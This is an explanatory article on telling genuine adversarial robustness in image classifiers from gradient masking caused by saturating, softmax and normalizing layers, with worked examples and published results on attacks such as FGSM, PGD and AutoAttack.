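# Telling real adversarial robustness from rescaled gradients in normalizing and sparsifying layers

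## How input gradients and decision boundaries can come apart

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. A classifier can label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly and still fail when each pixel shifts by an amount too small to see. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated size limit, so that the model misclassifies it.

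One approach to making networks robust is to add layers that imitate operations in the nervous system. Some of these layers saturate, meaning that their output levels off. Others divide each unit's activity by that of its neighbours, or silence all but the strongest units. Networks with these layers often withstand standard attacks, but most of those attacks follow a gradient, and all of these layers change gradients. A good result can therefore mean that adversarial examples are farther from the original inputs, or only that attacks can no longer find them by following the gradient.

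### Distances, attacks and robust accuracy

A size limit requires a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The Euclidean norm is straight-line length. The max norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a common max-norm limit is 8/255, which lets every pixel value change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. With two classes, the difference between the logits can serve as a single score, and the boundary lies where that score is zero. An input's boundary distance is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest change that alters its predicted class. If a correctly classified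 input has a boundary distance above the attacker's size limit, no adversarial example exists for it.

Exact boundary distances usually take too much computation to find for large networks, so researchers attack the network and measure its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under a given attack and limit on perturbation size. This is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against all perturbations within that limit, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed.

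The attacks need a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The usual one is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The input gradient is the derivative of the loss (or of a score) with respect to the input, and it shows which small changes raise the loss fastest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which takes one step:

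x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is the loss and ε is the max-norm limit. Every coordinate moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. With ε = 0.25, this one step gave a simple classifier of handwritten digits an error rate of 99.9%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps and moves the input back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They also trained networks on the examples PGD finds, which is called adversarial training.

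*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts the model as failing on an input if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a ratio of logit differences. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The fourth, Square, queries the model without using gradients. On 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and more than ten percentage points lower in 13.

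Even AutoAttack is a fixed procedure. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used adaptive attacks to get past thirteen published defences, almost all of which had already been tested against attacks billed as adaptive.

### One score, rescaled and shifted

Take a classifier with two inputs and the score

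s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5,

which predicts the positive class when s is at least 0. At the input (2, 1) the score is 5. The gradient of the score is (3, 4), with length √(9 + 16) = 5. A move straight against the gradient lowers the score by 5 per unit of distance, so the Euclidean boundary distance is exactly 1, and the nearest boundary point is (1.4, 0.2). In the max norm both coordinates can fall together, the score drops by 7 per unit, and the distance is 5/7, about 0.71. FGSM finds that shortest max-norm route. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, for a linear two-class score the method is exact.

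If the score s is passed through a strictly increasing function g with g(0) = 0, the chain rule multiplies its input gradient by g′(s), the slope of g at the current score. The decision boundary doesn't move, because g(s) is zero exactly where s is zero and has the same sign as s everywhere else. Predictions and distances to the boundary therefore stay the same, even though g′(s) can be almost any positive number and can make the gradient much larger or smaller.

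| Score that the model outputs | Value at (2, 1) | Gradient length | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| s/1000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| s³ | 125 | 375 | 1 |
| s + 3 | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| (s + 3)/1000 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 1.6 |

Rows two and three rescale the gradient, making it a thousand times smaller or 75 times larger, without moving the boundary. Adding 3 moves the boundary 0.6 farther from (2, 1) without changing the gradient. The same shift brings the boundary closer to inputs of the negative class, and a real gain in robustness requires more distance on both sides. The last row combines rescaling with the shift. An evaluator who looked only at gradient length would think the model a thousand times less sensitive than the original, but the distance from (2, 1) to the boundary has grown only from 1 to 1.6.

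With more than two classes, multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes no prediction, because the largest logit stays the largest.

### When rescaling stops an attack

If an attack steps by a fixed multiple of the raw gradient, its step size depends on the gradient's length. With a multiplier of 0.1, the attack on s moves 0.5 per step and reaches the boundary in two steps. On s/1000 it needs 2,000. FGSM is unaffected because it uses only the gradient's signs, which are the same for (3, 4) and (0.003, 0.004). PGD in its usual form also discards length, by taking the sign under the max norm and scaling the gradient to unit length under the Euclidean norm. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves a stronger property for FAB, that its output is the same after any positive rescaling of the logits.

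So in exact arithmetic, a pure rescaling should stop none of these attacks. In practice some of them fail, because scores that are too large make the gradient of the loss round to zero. For an input of the positive class, the two-class cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and its gradient is −1/(1 + eˢ) times the gradient of the score s. At s = 5 that factor has a harmless magnitude of about 0.007. Multiplying the score by 100 shrinks it to roughly 10⁻²¹⁷, far below 10⁻³⁸, which is about the smallest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic holds at full precision. The computer therefore returns a gradient of zero, and since the sign of zero is zero, FGSM returns the original input.

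Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, trained a network with its logits divided by a "temperature" of up to 100 and removed the division afterwards, which left the logits far larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the average total size of the logits at 482, against 5.8 in an ordinary network. The attack that the method's inventors had used succeeded on 0.45% of images. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 again before taking gradients through the softmax, simplified the rule for choosing pixels, and succeeded on 96.4%. The same modified attack succeeded on 86% of images for an unprotected network, so they found no added robustness from distillation.

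Input gradients can vanish near a decision boundary without anyone intending it. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested undefended classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one filled-in bubble, a network gave logits of about 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class, around 3 × 10⁻⁴³, was computed as zero, and so was every entry of the input gradient. A similar-looking mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 gave a usable gradient. Under a cross-entropy attack, one network had 16.8% robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255 and 64.7% at 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the limit, because a larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does. When the attack used the difference of the logits as its loss, robust accuracy was 0% at every limit, which shows that the decision boundary was close to the inputs.

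Rounding is the simplest failure, but a layer can also change the gradient's direction. Suppose a layer in the two-input example is flat for x₂ in a small range around 1 and passes x₂ through unchanged elsewhere, with steep ramps joining the two. The point (1.4, 0.2) stays on the boundary, but the gradient at (2, 1) is now (3, 0) instead of (3, 4). An attack that follows this gradient changes only x₁ and has to move about 1.67 to reach the boundary, while the true distances are 1 in L2 and 0.71 in L∞. Using only the gradient's signs does not help here. A random starting point, which PGD commonly uses, may help by moving x₂ off the flat stretch.

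Jumps make the mismatch between gradient and boundary distance worse. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a staircase function that rounds every input up to the next multiple of 1/255. Its output looks almost the same as the original input, but its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps. Applying this function before the two-input classifier makes the gradient vanish, while the boundary distance stays between 1 and 1.006.

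Gradient masking is any condition in which a model's gradients are of little use for finding adversarial examples that nevertheless exist. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which also distinguishes robustness to infinitesimal changes, which amounts to masking, from robustness to finite changes. An input gradient describes only the effect of infinitesimal changes. Gradient rescaling is the easiest form of masking to undo.

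### The three types of obfuscated gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave the classification that most later work uses. They reserved "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design, which they found in seven of the nine defences they examined.

Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect, either because an operation has no derivative or because the computation is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time, which makes the gradient from a single draw a poor estimate of the average gradient. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very deep computation, typically when a defence repeatedly feeds its output back in as input and the derivatives multiply.

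Thresholding layers can produce shattered gradients. The clearest case is k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps a layer's k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can change which activations are kept, making the output jump. Sparse coding represents an input with a few elements of a learned dictionary. It usually finds those elements through repeated rounds of competition, so it can combine thresholds with the long chains of derivatives that make gradients vanish. Adding noise to either kind of layer also makes its gradients stochastic.

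Saturating layers are hard to classify. Their tiny slopes suggest "vanishing" gradients, but Athalye and colleagues tied that label to deep, repeated computation and counted numerical instability as shattering. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) restated this third type as gradients too small or too large to be useful, which would include saturation. Whichever label is used, the practical question is whether the gradient has become exactly zero or is merely small.

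Divisive normalization, which divides each unit's activity by a constant plus the pooled activity of other units, fits the scheme worst. It is smooth and deterministic, and it needs only one pass. It can shrink a gradient or change its direction without producing any of the obvious symptoms, so it is better to measure its effect than to infer it from the type of layer.

### Why researchers looked to the brain

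These brain-inspired layers are appealing because people are not fooled by the tiny changes that fool networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had traced the weakness to linear summation, where thousands of small changes, each harmless alone, add up to a large change in the score. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017), Nayebi and Ganguli noted that active processes in the branches of real neurons limit linear addition to some tens or hundreds of inputs and make the response switch-like. They trained networks to saturate in a similar way. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) borrowed sparse coding and hard thresholds. *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations* (2022) used divisive normalization to let strong activations suppress weak ones, and reported better resistance to adversarial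 changes without adversarial training.

*ConwayNet* (2026) is a recent example of this idea. It adds lateral inhibition, in which active units suppress their neighbours, and reports double-digit gains in accuracy under noise for a shallow convolutional network. Noise is a much weaker test than an attack, because random changes that average to zero mostly cancel along any particular direction, including the one that leads to the decision boundary.

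### How much of a gain is real

In the two-input example, the boundary could not move because the increasing function acted on the final score. Most real layers sit in the middle of a network. If g acts on 3x₁ and 4x₂ separately before the sum, the boundary becomes the curve g(3x₁) + g(4x₂) = 5, which is generally a different set of points, and training with g in place also changes the weights. A saturating or normalizing layer inside a network will therefore usually change both the gradient and the boundary, so the extent to which it masks gradients is a matter of degree. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) also treats masking this way.

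Croce and Hein's results show how wide the range is. All three of the following networks classify small colour photographs, with a max-norm limit of about 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.75% robust accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 44.04% under the whole of AutoAttack, so almost nothing in the first figure came from masking. A network by Pang and colleagues went from 89.48% to 0%. In between was one by Atzmon and colleagues, which fell from 79.67% to 40.22%. Nearly all the entries of its gradient were zero until Croce and Hein divided its logits by a constant. About half of its apparent robustness was an artefact of scale, and the other half survived everything in AutoAttack. (The makers of the last two networks had published 31.4% and 43.17%, so they had not been taken in by the cross-entropy figure.)

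The problem persists in recent work. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a training method whose networks strongly resist standard gradient attacks, but one of them keeps only 0.20% robust accuracy when the attack's loss is changed from cross-entropy to the ratio of logit differences. An extra penalty on the logits raises that to 28.36%, but somewhat lowers robust accuracy under the cross-entropy attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature survey with an automated testing tool, still lists gradient masking as an unsettled problem and finds no single procedure that covers deterministic models, randomized models, multimodal models, and AI agents.

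## Saturating units and gradients too small to compute

A saturating unit's output changes with its input over a narrow range and levels off outside that range. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises from 0 to 1 with slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 at z = 0 and about 0.000045 at z = 10. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1 with slope 1 − tanh²(z), which falls from 1 at z = 0 to about 0.00018 at z = 5.

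In a deep network, the chain rule multiplies these slopes together, along with the weights between layers. Three sigmoid layers with every unit at z = 10 contribute a factor of about 10⁻¹³. Nine such layers contribute about 10⁻³⁹, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to hold at full precision. Larger weights usually make this worse, because doubling a unit's weights and bias doubles one factor in the product but also doubles z, which roughly squares the slope.

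Suppose the two-input classifier outputs tanh(20s), where s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 as before. At (2, 1), s is 5, so the output is tanh(100). The exact slope there is about 10⁻⁸⁵, but the computed slope is zero because tanh(100) rounds to 1 and 1 − 1² is 0. This happens even in 64-bit arithmetic, which can represent numbers far smaller than 10⁻⁸⁵. The boundary is still the line s = 0, at a Euclidean distance of 1 from the point.

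Suppose a model outputs tanh(20s), where s = 3x + 4y − 5 and the decision boundary is at s = 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to 1 once its input passes about 9, so the gradient is zero wherever s is above about 0.45. An attack that starts at (2, 1), where s is 5, and moves straight toward the boundary would have no gradient for the first 91% of the way. If the attacker replaces the 20 with 0.2, the gradient at (2, 1) becomes about (0.25, 0.34), which points in the direction of (3, 4). Moving against it reaches the boundary after a distance of 1, and the original model has the same boundary. Dividing the output tanh(20s) by 100 wouldn't help, because the slope is already zero before the division.

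### When the softmax rounds to 1

The softmax saturates too. With two classes, if the true class's logit leads by m, its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 leaves it at 1, and e⁻ᵐ is that small once m passes 16.6. A lead of about 17 therefore gives a probability of exactly 1 and a cross-entropy loss of exactly 0. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, put the threshold at 5.5 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and at 36.7 for 64-bit numbers. With more classes, e⁻ᵐ becomes a sum of such terms, one for each other class, so the lead over each has to be a little larger.

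The gradient disappears in two stages as the true class's logit increases its lead over the others. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit is that class's probability minus 1, and for every other logit it is the class's probability. Once the lead passes 16.6, the true class's derivative rounds to zero. The other derivatives keep tiny positive values until the lead reaches about 88, where they underflow, or become too small for the format to hold.

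When the lead is between 17 and 88, an attack still receives the part of the gradient that raises the wrong logits, but not the part that lowers the right one. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so tiny values do no harm, but the missing part can change those signs. Of the two ballot marks in the previous section, the one with a usable gradient had a lead of 36.6, and the one with no gradient had a lead of 97.8, above the upper limit of 88.

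Barron and colleagues fix the earlier stage by computing the true class's derivative as minus the sum of the others. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, standard code returns a loss of zero, while theirs returns the correct value, about 3 × 10⁻⁸. They wrote their code for training, but attacks use the same derivative. The fix works until the true class's logit leads the others by about 88.

Ordinary training can make gradients too small to compute. Humayun and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks became robust to PGD when training continued long after they fitted their data, and attributed this "delayed robustness" to a reorganization of the input space. Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, reproduced the effect with a four-layer network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. Robust accuracy was far lower when they ran PGD with the logits scaled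 down so that no two differed by more than 20. When they trained in 64-bit precision instead of 32-bit, the delayed robustness never appeared.

Extra precision helped less with an 18-layer network trained on colour photographs. Cross-entropy training keeps enlarging the logits, and within a million updates they were too large for even 64-bit arithmetic to compute the gradients. PGD with rescaled logits reduced that network's accuracy to almost zero.

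Van den Beemt and colleagues also saw robustness to PGD increase in digit networks trained with squared error, which involves no softmax, so softmax rounding can't explain all of their results. In those networks, an unstable optimizer had left many units permanently inactive. Some of the digit networks also kept a little robustness under the stronger attacks. This robustness may be real, since a network with fewer working units could be harder to attack, or a better attack might remove it.

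### The saturation defence

Saturation was a side effect in these cases, but Nayebi and Ganguli produced it deliberately. They imitated the switch-like behaviour of dendrites, the branches of a neuron that receive its inputs. Many parts of a dendrite are either far below or far above threshold, where a small change in input has little effect.

Nayebi and Ganguli did not simulate dendrites. They trained ordinary networks with an extra penalty that pushes every unit towards its flat region:

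λ · Σₗ Σᵢ φ(hᵢˡ)

Here hᵢˡ is the input to unit i in layer l, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and φ measures how far the unit is from saturation. For sigmoid units, φ is the slope of the sigmoid. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) is flat for negative inputs, where it outputs zero, and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so φ(z) is max(0, z). Penalizing the derivative of the whole network would have been more direct, but it takes too much computation in a large network. They had to introduce the penalty gradually, raising λ for the sigmoid network from 0 to 1.74 in steps of 0.001.

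They tested three kinds of network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, against FGSM attacks with a max-norm limit of 0.25. Each cell gives accuracy on unmodified digits, then accuracy under attack.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.6%, 0% | 92.27%, 81.71% | 97.01%, 94.43% |
| ReLU | 98.1%, 0.41% | 92.29%, 91.04% | 95.24%, 94.59% |
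| Convolutional | 99.35%, 5.62% | 99.32%, 83.83% | 99.33%, 98.45% |

The saturated networks outperformed adversarial training in every row without being trained on adversarial examples. They also resisted longer attacks. In one case, 30 million steps of gradient descent failed to make a saturated network classify a 3 as a 7. L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss, failed on most attempts after 1,000 steps, though it usually fooled an ordinary network in one or two steps. But both attacks used the gradient of cross-entropy, so a gradient of zero would stop them just as it stops FGSM.

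Nayebi and Ganguli explained the results partly by flatness. The output probabilities barely changed over long distances in input space, then switched suddenly at the boundary. The function tanh(20s) behaves the same way, but its flatness doesn't change the distance to the boundary, which is still 1.

Another part of their argument did concern distance. Saturated networks had a few very large weights and many near zero. For a linear classifier with two perpendicular weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, the smallest max-norm change that alters the class of the input w₁ is

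‖w₁‖₂² / ‖w₂ − w₁‖₁

The ratio divides the squared Euclidean length of w₁ by the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors' entries. Relative to the typical size of the input's entries, this ratio was almost 40% higher for random weights with a heavy-tailed distribution than for normally distributed ones. It was as much as 300% higher for weights drawn from a saturated network than for weights from an ordinary network. These are real gains in boundary distance, but only for a linear classifier with randomly drawn weights, and they do not measure the distance in the trained network.

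### Brendel and Bethge's reply

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero, compared with none in an ordinary network. The remaining elements were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than normal. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero, so FGSM left the image and its classification unchanged. The attack succeeded on 62% of the remaining images.

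Brendel and Bethge addressed this problem by lowering the gain, the number that multiplies a sigmoid's input. Lowering it slightly leaves a heavily saturated unit's output almost unchanged but makes its slope much larger. FGSM worked well once the gain was below about 10⁻³. They used the low-gain network only to create the adversarial images, then tested those images on the saturated network at full gain. The saturated network's accuracy was 96.6% under plain FGSM but 1.7% on these images. An ordinary sigmoid network scored 2.5% under plain FGSM, so the saturated one showed no added robustness.

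In the ReLU network the softmax was saturated, so they scaled down the final layer's activations instead. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

Brendel and Bethge got these figures from a reimplementation, without access to the original code. Their weights and activations looked much like the published ones, but they could not rule out unintended differences. They also did not test the convolutional network, which had the best published result. Their reply shows that the same training penalty can produce the same apparent robustness even when adversarial examples are easy to find, but it doesn't prove that the original networks were equally vulnerable.

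Fontana (2021), in *AND/OR Trade-off in Artificial Neurons*, explained why saturation alone may not protect a network. If a unit's positive weights have a large sum, a moderate change in its inputs can move it from one flat end of the sigmoid to the other. Fontana kept a saturation term but forced each unit's positive weights to sum to 1, along with other changes. On MNIST, with a max-norm limit of 0.25, a four-layer network kept 76.9% accuracy under FGSM and 66.1% under PGD, while an ordinarily trained network kept 0.2% under FGSM. Limiting the weights could plausibly move the boundary, but both attacks took their gradients from a network trained to saturate, so the figures need the same check that Brendel and Bethge applied.

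### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation saturates only the final softmax. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The method trains two networks with the same architecture, one after the other, dividing the logits by a temperature T in both. The second network is trained on the first network's output probabilities, such as 0.6 for the digit 7 and 0.4 for the digit 1, instead of the original labels.

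The derivative of the softmax output contains a factor of 1/T, so a high temperature makes the network less sensitive to its input if the logits stay fixed. This was the argument for defensive distillation, but training changes the logits. A network trained at T = 100 can cancel the division by learning logits about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when T is set back to 1 for testing. Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation shrank the gradients used in attacks by a factor of 10³⁰. A saturated softmax's gradient shrinks as e⁻ᵐ, where m is the largest logit's lead over the next largest, so increasing m by about 69 would be enough to shrink the gradients by that factor.

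Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method also withstood FGSM. A saturated softmax would produce that result even if the decision boundary had not moved.

The original attack, which changes a few pixels at a time, had a different problem. It chose pixels by their effect on the logits, weighting every logit equally. Carlini and Wagner explained that it could reject a useful pixel because a very unlikely class's logit would rise from −40 to −20, which has no effect on the prediction. Distillation made these irrelevant changes a hundred times larger. Using the softmax output corrected the weighting but made the gradients vanish, so Carlini and Wagner also had to divide the logits by T. Their successful attacks on the distilled network changed 36 pixels on average, compared with 45 for an ordinary network.

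*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a revised version.

### How much to shrink the logits

Dividing by T works when the attacker knows the defender's temperature, but for other networks the attacker has to choose a factor. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, studied this problem in binary networks, which save memory by restricting every weight to −1 or +1. These networks looked unusually robust. On small colour photographs with a max-norm limit of 8/255, one binary network kept 26.98% accuracy under PGD, while its full-precision counterpart fell to 0%. The binary network still had 17.91% accuracy when PGD used twenty random restarts.

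Gupta and Ajanthan multiplied the logits by a positive number β before the softmax, which leaves every prediction unchanged. The gradient can still be too small if β is so large that the softmax stays saturated, or if β is very small, because β multiplies the gradient directly. One of their rules for choosing β starts from the network's average sensitivity to its input, then keeps the true class's probability at or below 0.99. With ten classes, this is guaranteed if the scaled logits span less than about 6.8. Another rule searches for the β that maximizes the curvature of the loss. Attacks using either rule reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

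The same rescaling hardly affected an adversarially trained binary network. Its accuracy fell from 41.34% under PGD to 40.67% under the better of the two rules, so saturation accounted for very little of its measured robustness.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) recompute the scaling factor at every attack step to maximize the gradient's main component relative to the largest possible rounding error. With two classes and an input that the model still classifies correctly, this makes the scaled lead about 1.28. An earlier version of their method always set the scaled lead to 1, which makes the component only about 3% smaller. This helps explain why the two versions give nearly identical results in their tests.

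### Losses that avoid the softmax

An attacker can also drop the softmax and work with the logits. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared seven attack objectives on an ordinary digit classifier. One measured the gap between the leading class and the attacker's chosen class. It succeeded in 100% of average-case attacks when applied to logits, but in 44% to 74% when applied to probabilities, depending on how the attack kept pixel values in range.

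Logits change almost linearly between an image and an adversarial example, whereas the probability stays nearly flat and then jumps. The gradient of the cross-entropy objective was about half a million times larger at the nearest adversarial example than at the original image. Carlini and Wagner used the logit difference instead and succeeded on every distilled network they attacked, without needing to know the temperature.

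The logit difference still grows with the logits, which matters to an attack that uses the gradient's raw length. The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), the second loss in AutoAttack, removes that dependence:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the true class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. The ratio needs at least three classes, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* used the numerator alone for the two-class ballot task.

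One of the ballot networks, trained only on clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles, may have been robust to small changes even though its gradients were masked. When the attack used cross-entropy, the network kept 100% accuracy even if the attacker could set every pixel freely. That is impossible for a working classifier, because the attacker could turn a blank bubble into a filled one. When the attack used the logit difference, robust accuracy was 0% at that limit and 50% at 64/255. It was still 100% at 8/255, so the cross-entropy figure for small changes may have been right.

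Logit-based losses are not always stronger than cross-entropy, because they use only two or three of the logits, while rescaled cross-entropy uses them all. The table below gives results from Yu and colleagues that show the difference. The max-norm limit was 8/255, and every attack except AutoAttack used the same 100-step version of PGD.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
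|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

The top row shows the network by Atzmon and colleagues from the previous section, and any of the alternative losses exposes most of its gradient masking. For fast adversarial training, a variant of the usual method that takes less computation, both logit-based losses do slightly worse than plain cross-entropy. The bottom row suggests that rounding doesn't explain every failure, since rescaling gains less than one percentage point there and AutoAttack's mixture of methods gains another seven.

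### Softmax inside vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information across them in attention layers. Each attention layer has its own softmax, which turns similarity scores between patches into weights. Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, measured the gap between the two largest scores entering these softmaxes. In a normally trained network, the gaps were in the tens in the first layer and in the hundreds in the last, more than enough to cause underflow.

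A logit-based loss doesn't help when the attention softmax saturates, because the saturation happens before the logits. This saturation removes less of the gradient than a saturated output softmax does. The attention weights multiply a separate set of values computed from the patches, and gradients can still flow back through those values. The attack loses only the part of the gradient that indicates how to redirect attention.

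Jain and Dutta multiplied the scores in every attention layer by 0.01. For an adversarially trained transformer on small colour photographs, this lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD from 61.10% to 59.43%. Tuning a separate factor for each layer lowered it further, to 58.01%. Multiplying the scores by 10 instead raised it to 66.78%.

Unlike rescaling the final logits, this scaling changes the classifier. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 87.43% to 87.31% with the tuned factors. An adversarial example found with the scaled network therefore counts only if it also fools the original.

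### Matching the remedy to the failure

To diagnose a zero gradient, it helps to follow it backwards from the loss to the layer where it first becomes zero. A remedy applied closer to the output than that layer cannot restore the gradient.

| Where the gradient is lost | What can restore it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| True class's term in the softmax (lead above about 17 in 32-bit) | Computing the loss and its logit derivatives in 64-bit, or the corrected formula | Fails again if the lead keeps growing |
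| Every term in the softmax (lead above about 88) | Rescaled logits, logit difference or DLR | Cannot repair earlier layers |
| Hidden sigmoid or tanh units | Lower gain in those layers | Changes the network, so test on the original |
| Attention softmaxes | Smaller scores in each attention layer | Changes the network, so test on the original |

Higher precision can also help in the second row, but van den Beemt and colleagues point out that the attacker must then run the whole backward pass in 64-bit, not just the loss.

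All these remedies require a nonzero derivative. Gupta and Ajanthan note that multiplying the logits has no effect in directions where the network's derivative is exactly zero. While a sigmoid always has a nonzero derivative, however small, a ReLU's derivative is exactly zero for negative inputs, and neither a lower gain nor more precise arithmetic will change that.

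## Divisive, batch and layer normalization

A sigmoid unit's slope depends only on its own input. A normalizing layer divides each activation by a measure of how active a pool of units is, so a unit's slope also depends on the other units in the pool. Divisive normalization comes from neuroscience, where it models how neurons suppress one another's responses. Engineers introduced batch and layer normalization to make networks train faster and more reliably.

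Ren, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Normalizing the Normalizers*, wrote all three as versions of one operation. The layer subtracts the mean of a pool of activations, then divides by the typical size of what remains:

vᵢ = zᵢ − mean(z)

yᵢ = vᵢ / √(σ² + mean(v²))

The versions differ mainly in which activations they pool. Batch and layer normalization also use a tiny constant σ, only to prevent division by zero.

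| Layer | Pool | At test time |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | The same unit or channel across a batch of inputs | Uses fixed averages from training |
| Layer normalization | All units in the layer, for one input | Recomputes the averages for each input |
| Divisive normalization | Neighbouring units, for one input | Recomputes the averages for each input |

The last column matters most to an attacker. At test time, batch normalization multiplies each channel by a constant and adds another constant, so it is equivalent to changing the weights of the layer before it. Unlike divisive and layer normalization, it cannot saturate or turn a gradient in a misleading direction.

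### The derivative

Without the subtraction, and with a weight wₖ for each unit in the pool, divisive normalization is

yᵢ = zᵢ / D, where D = √(σ² + Σₖ wₖzₖ²)

and its derivative is

∂yᵢ/∂zⱼ = (1/D) · (δᵢⱼ − wⱼyᵢyⱼ)

Here δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The factor 1/D shrinks all the derivatives when the pool is active. The product wⱼyᵢyⱼ is the suppression term. Raising zⱼ raises D, which pulls the other outputs towards zero.

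Neuroscientists often square the numerator as well. *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* uses zᵢ²/(σ² + Σⱼ zⱼ²), with inputs between 0 and 1 and σ at about 0.1, the value measured in the primary visual cortex. For a unit that is active alone, the slope is 5 at z = 0.1 but only 0.02 at z = 1, so the unit saturates much like a sigmoid. A second unit at 1 also flattens the response, reducing the first unit's slope at z = 0.1 from 5 to 0.19.

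When σ is zero, multiplying the layer's whole input by a positive number c doesn't change its output: f(cx) = f(x). Differentiating with respect to c, at c = 1, gives

J(x)x = 0

where J is the matrix of derivatives. The layer therefore passes no gradient along its own input. Differentiating with respect to x instead gives J(cx) = J(x)/c, so doubling the input halves the rest of the gradient.

RMSNorm, a simplified layer normalization that skips the subtraction, shows both effects in one expression. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives its derivative as

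J = (√d / ‖x‖) · (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

for an input with d entries and Euclidean length ‖x‖. The bracket is a projection, which deletes the component along x and leaves everything perpendicular to it intact. Full layer normalization deletes two directions, as a proof in *KiteNorm* (2026) shows: an equal change to every activation, and a change along the input after subtraction of its mean. It divides what is left by the activations' standard deviation.

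These missing directions barely hinder an attacker when the input is large. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. A scale-invariant first layer makes the network insensitive to an equal percentage change in every value, but that is only one direction, and the attacker can still use the other 3,071.

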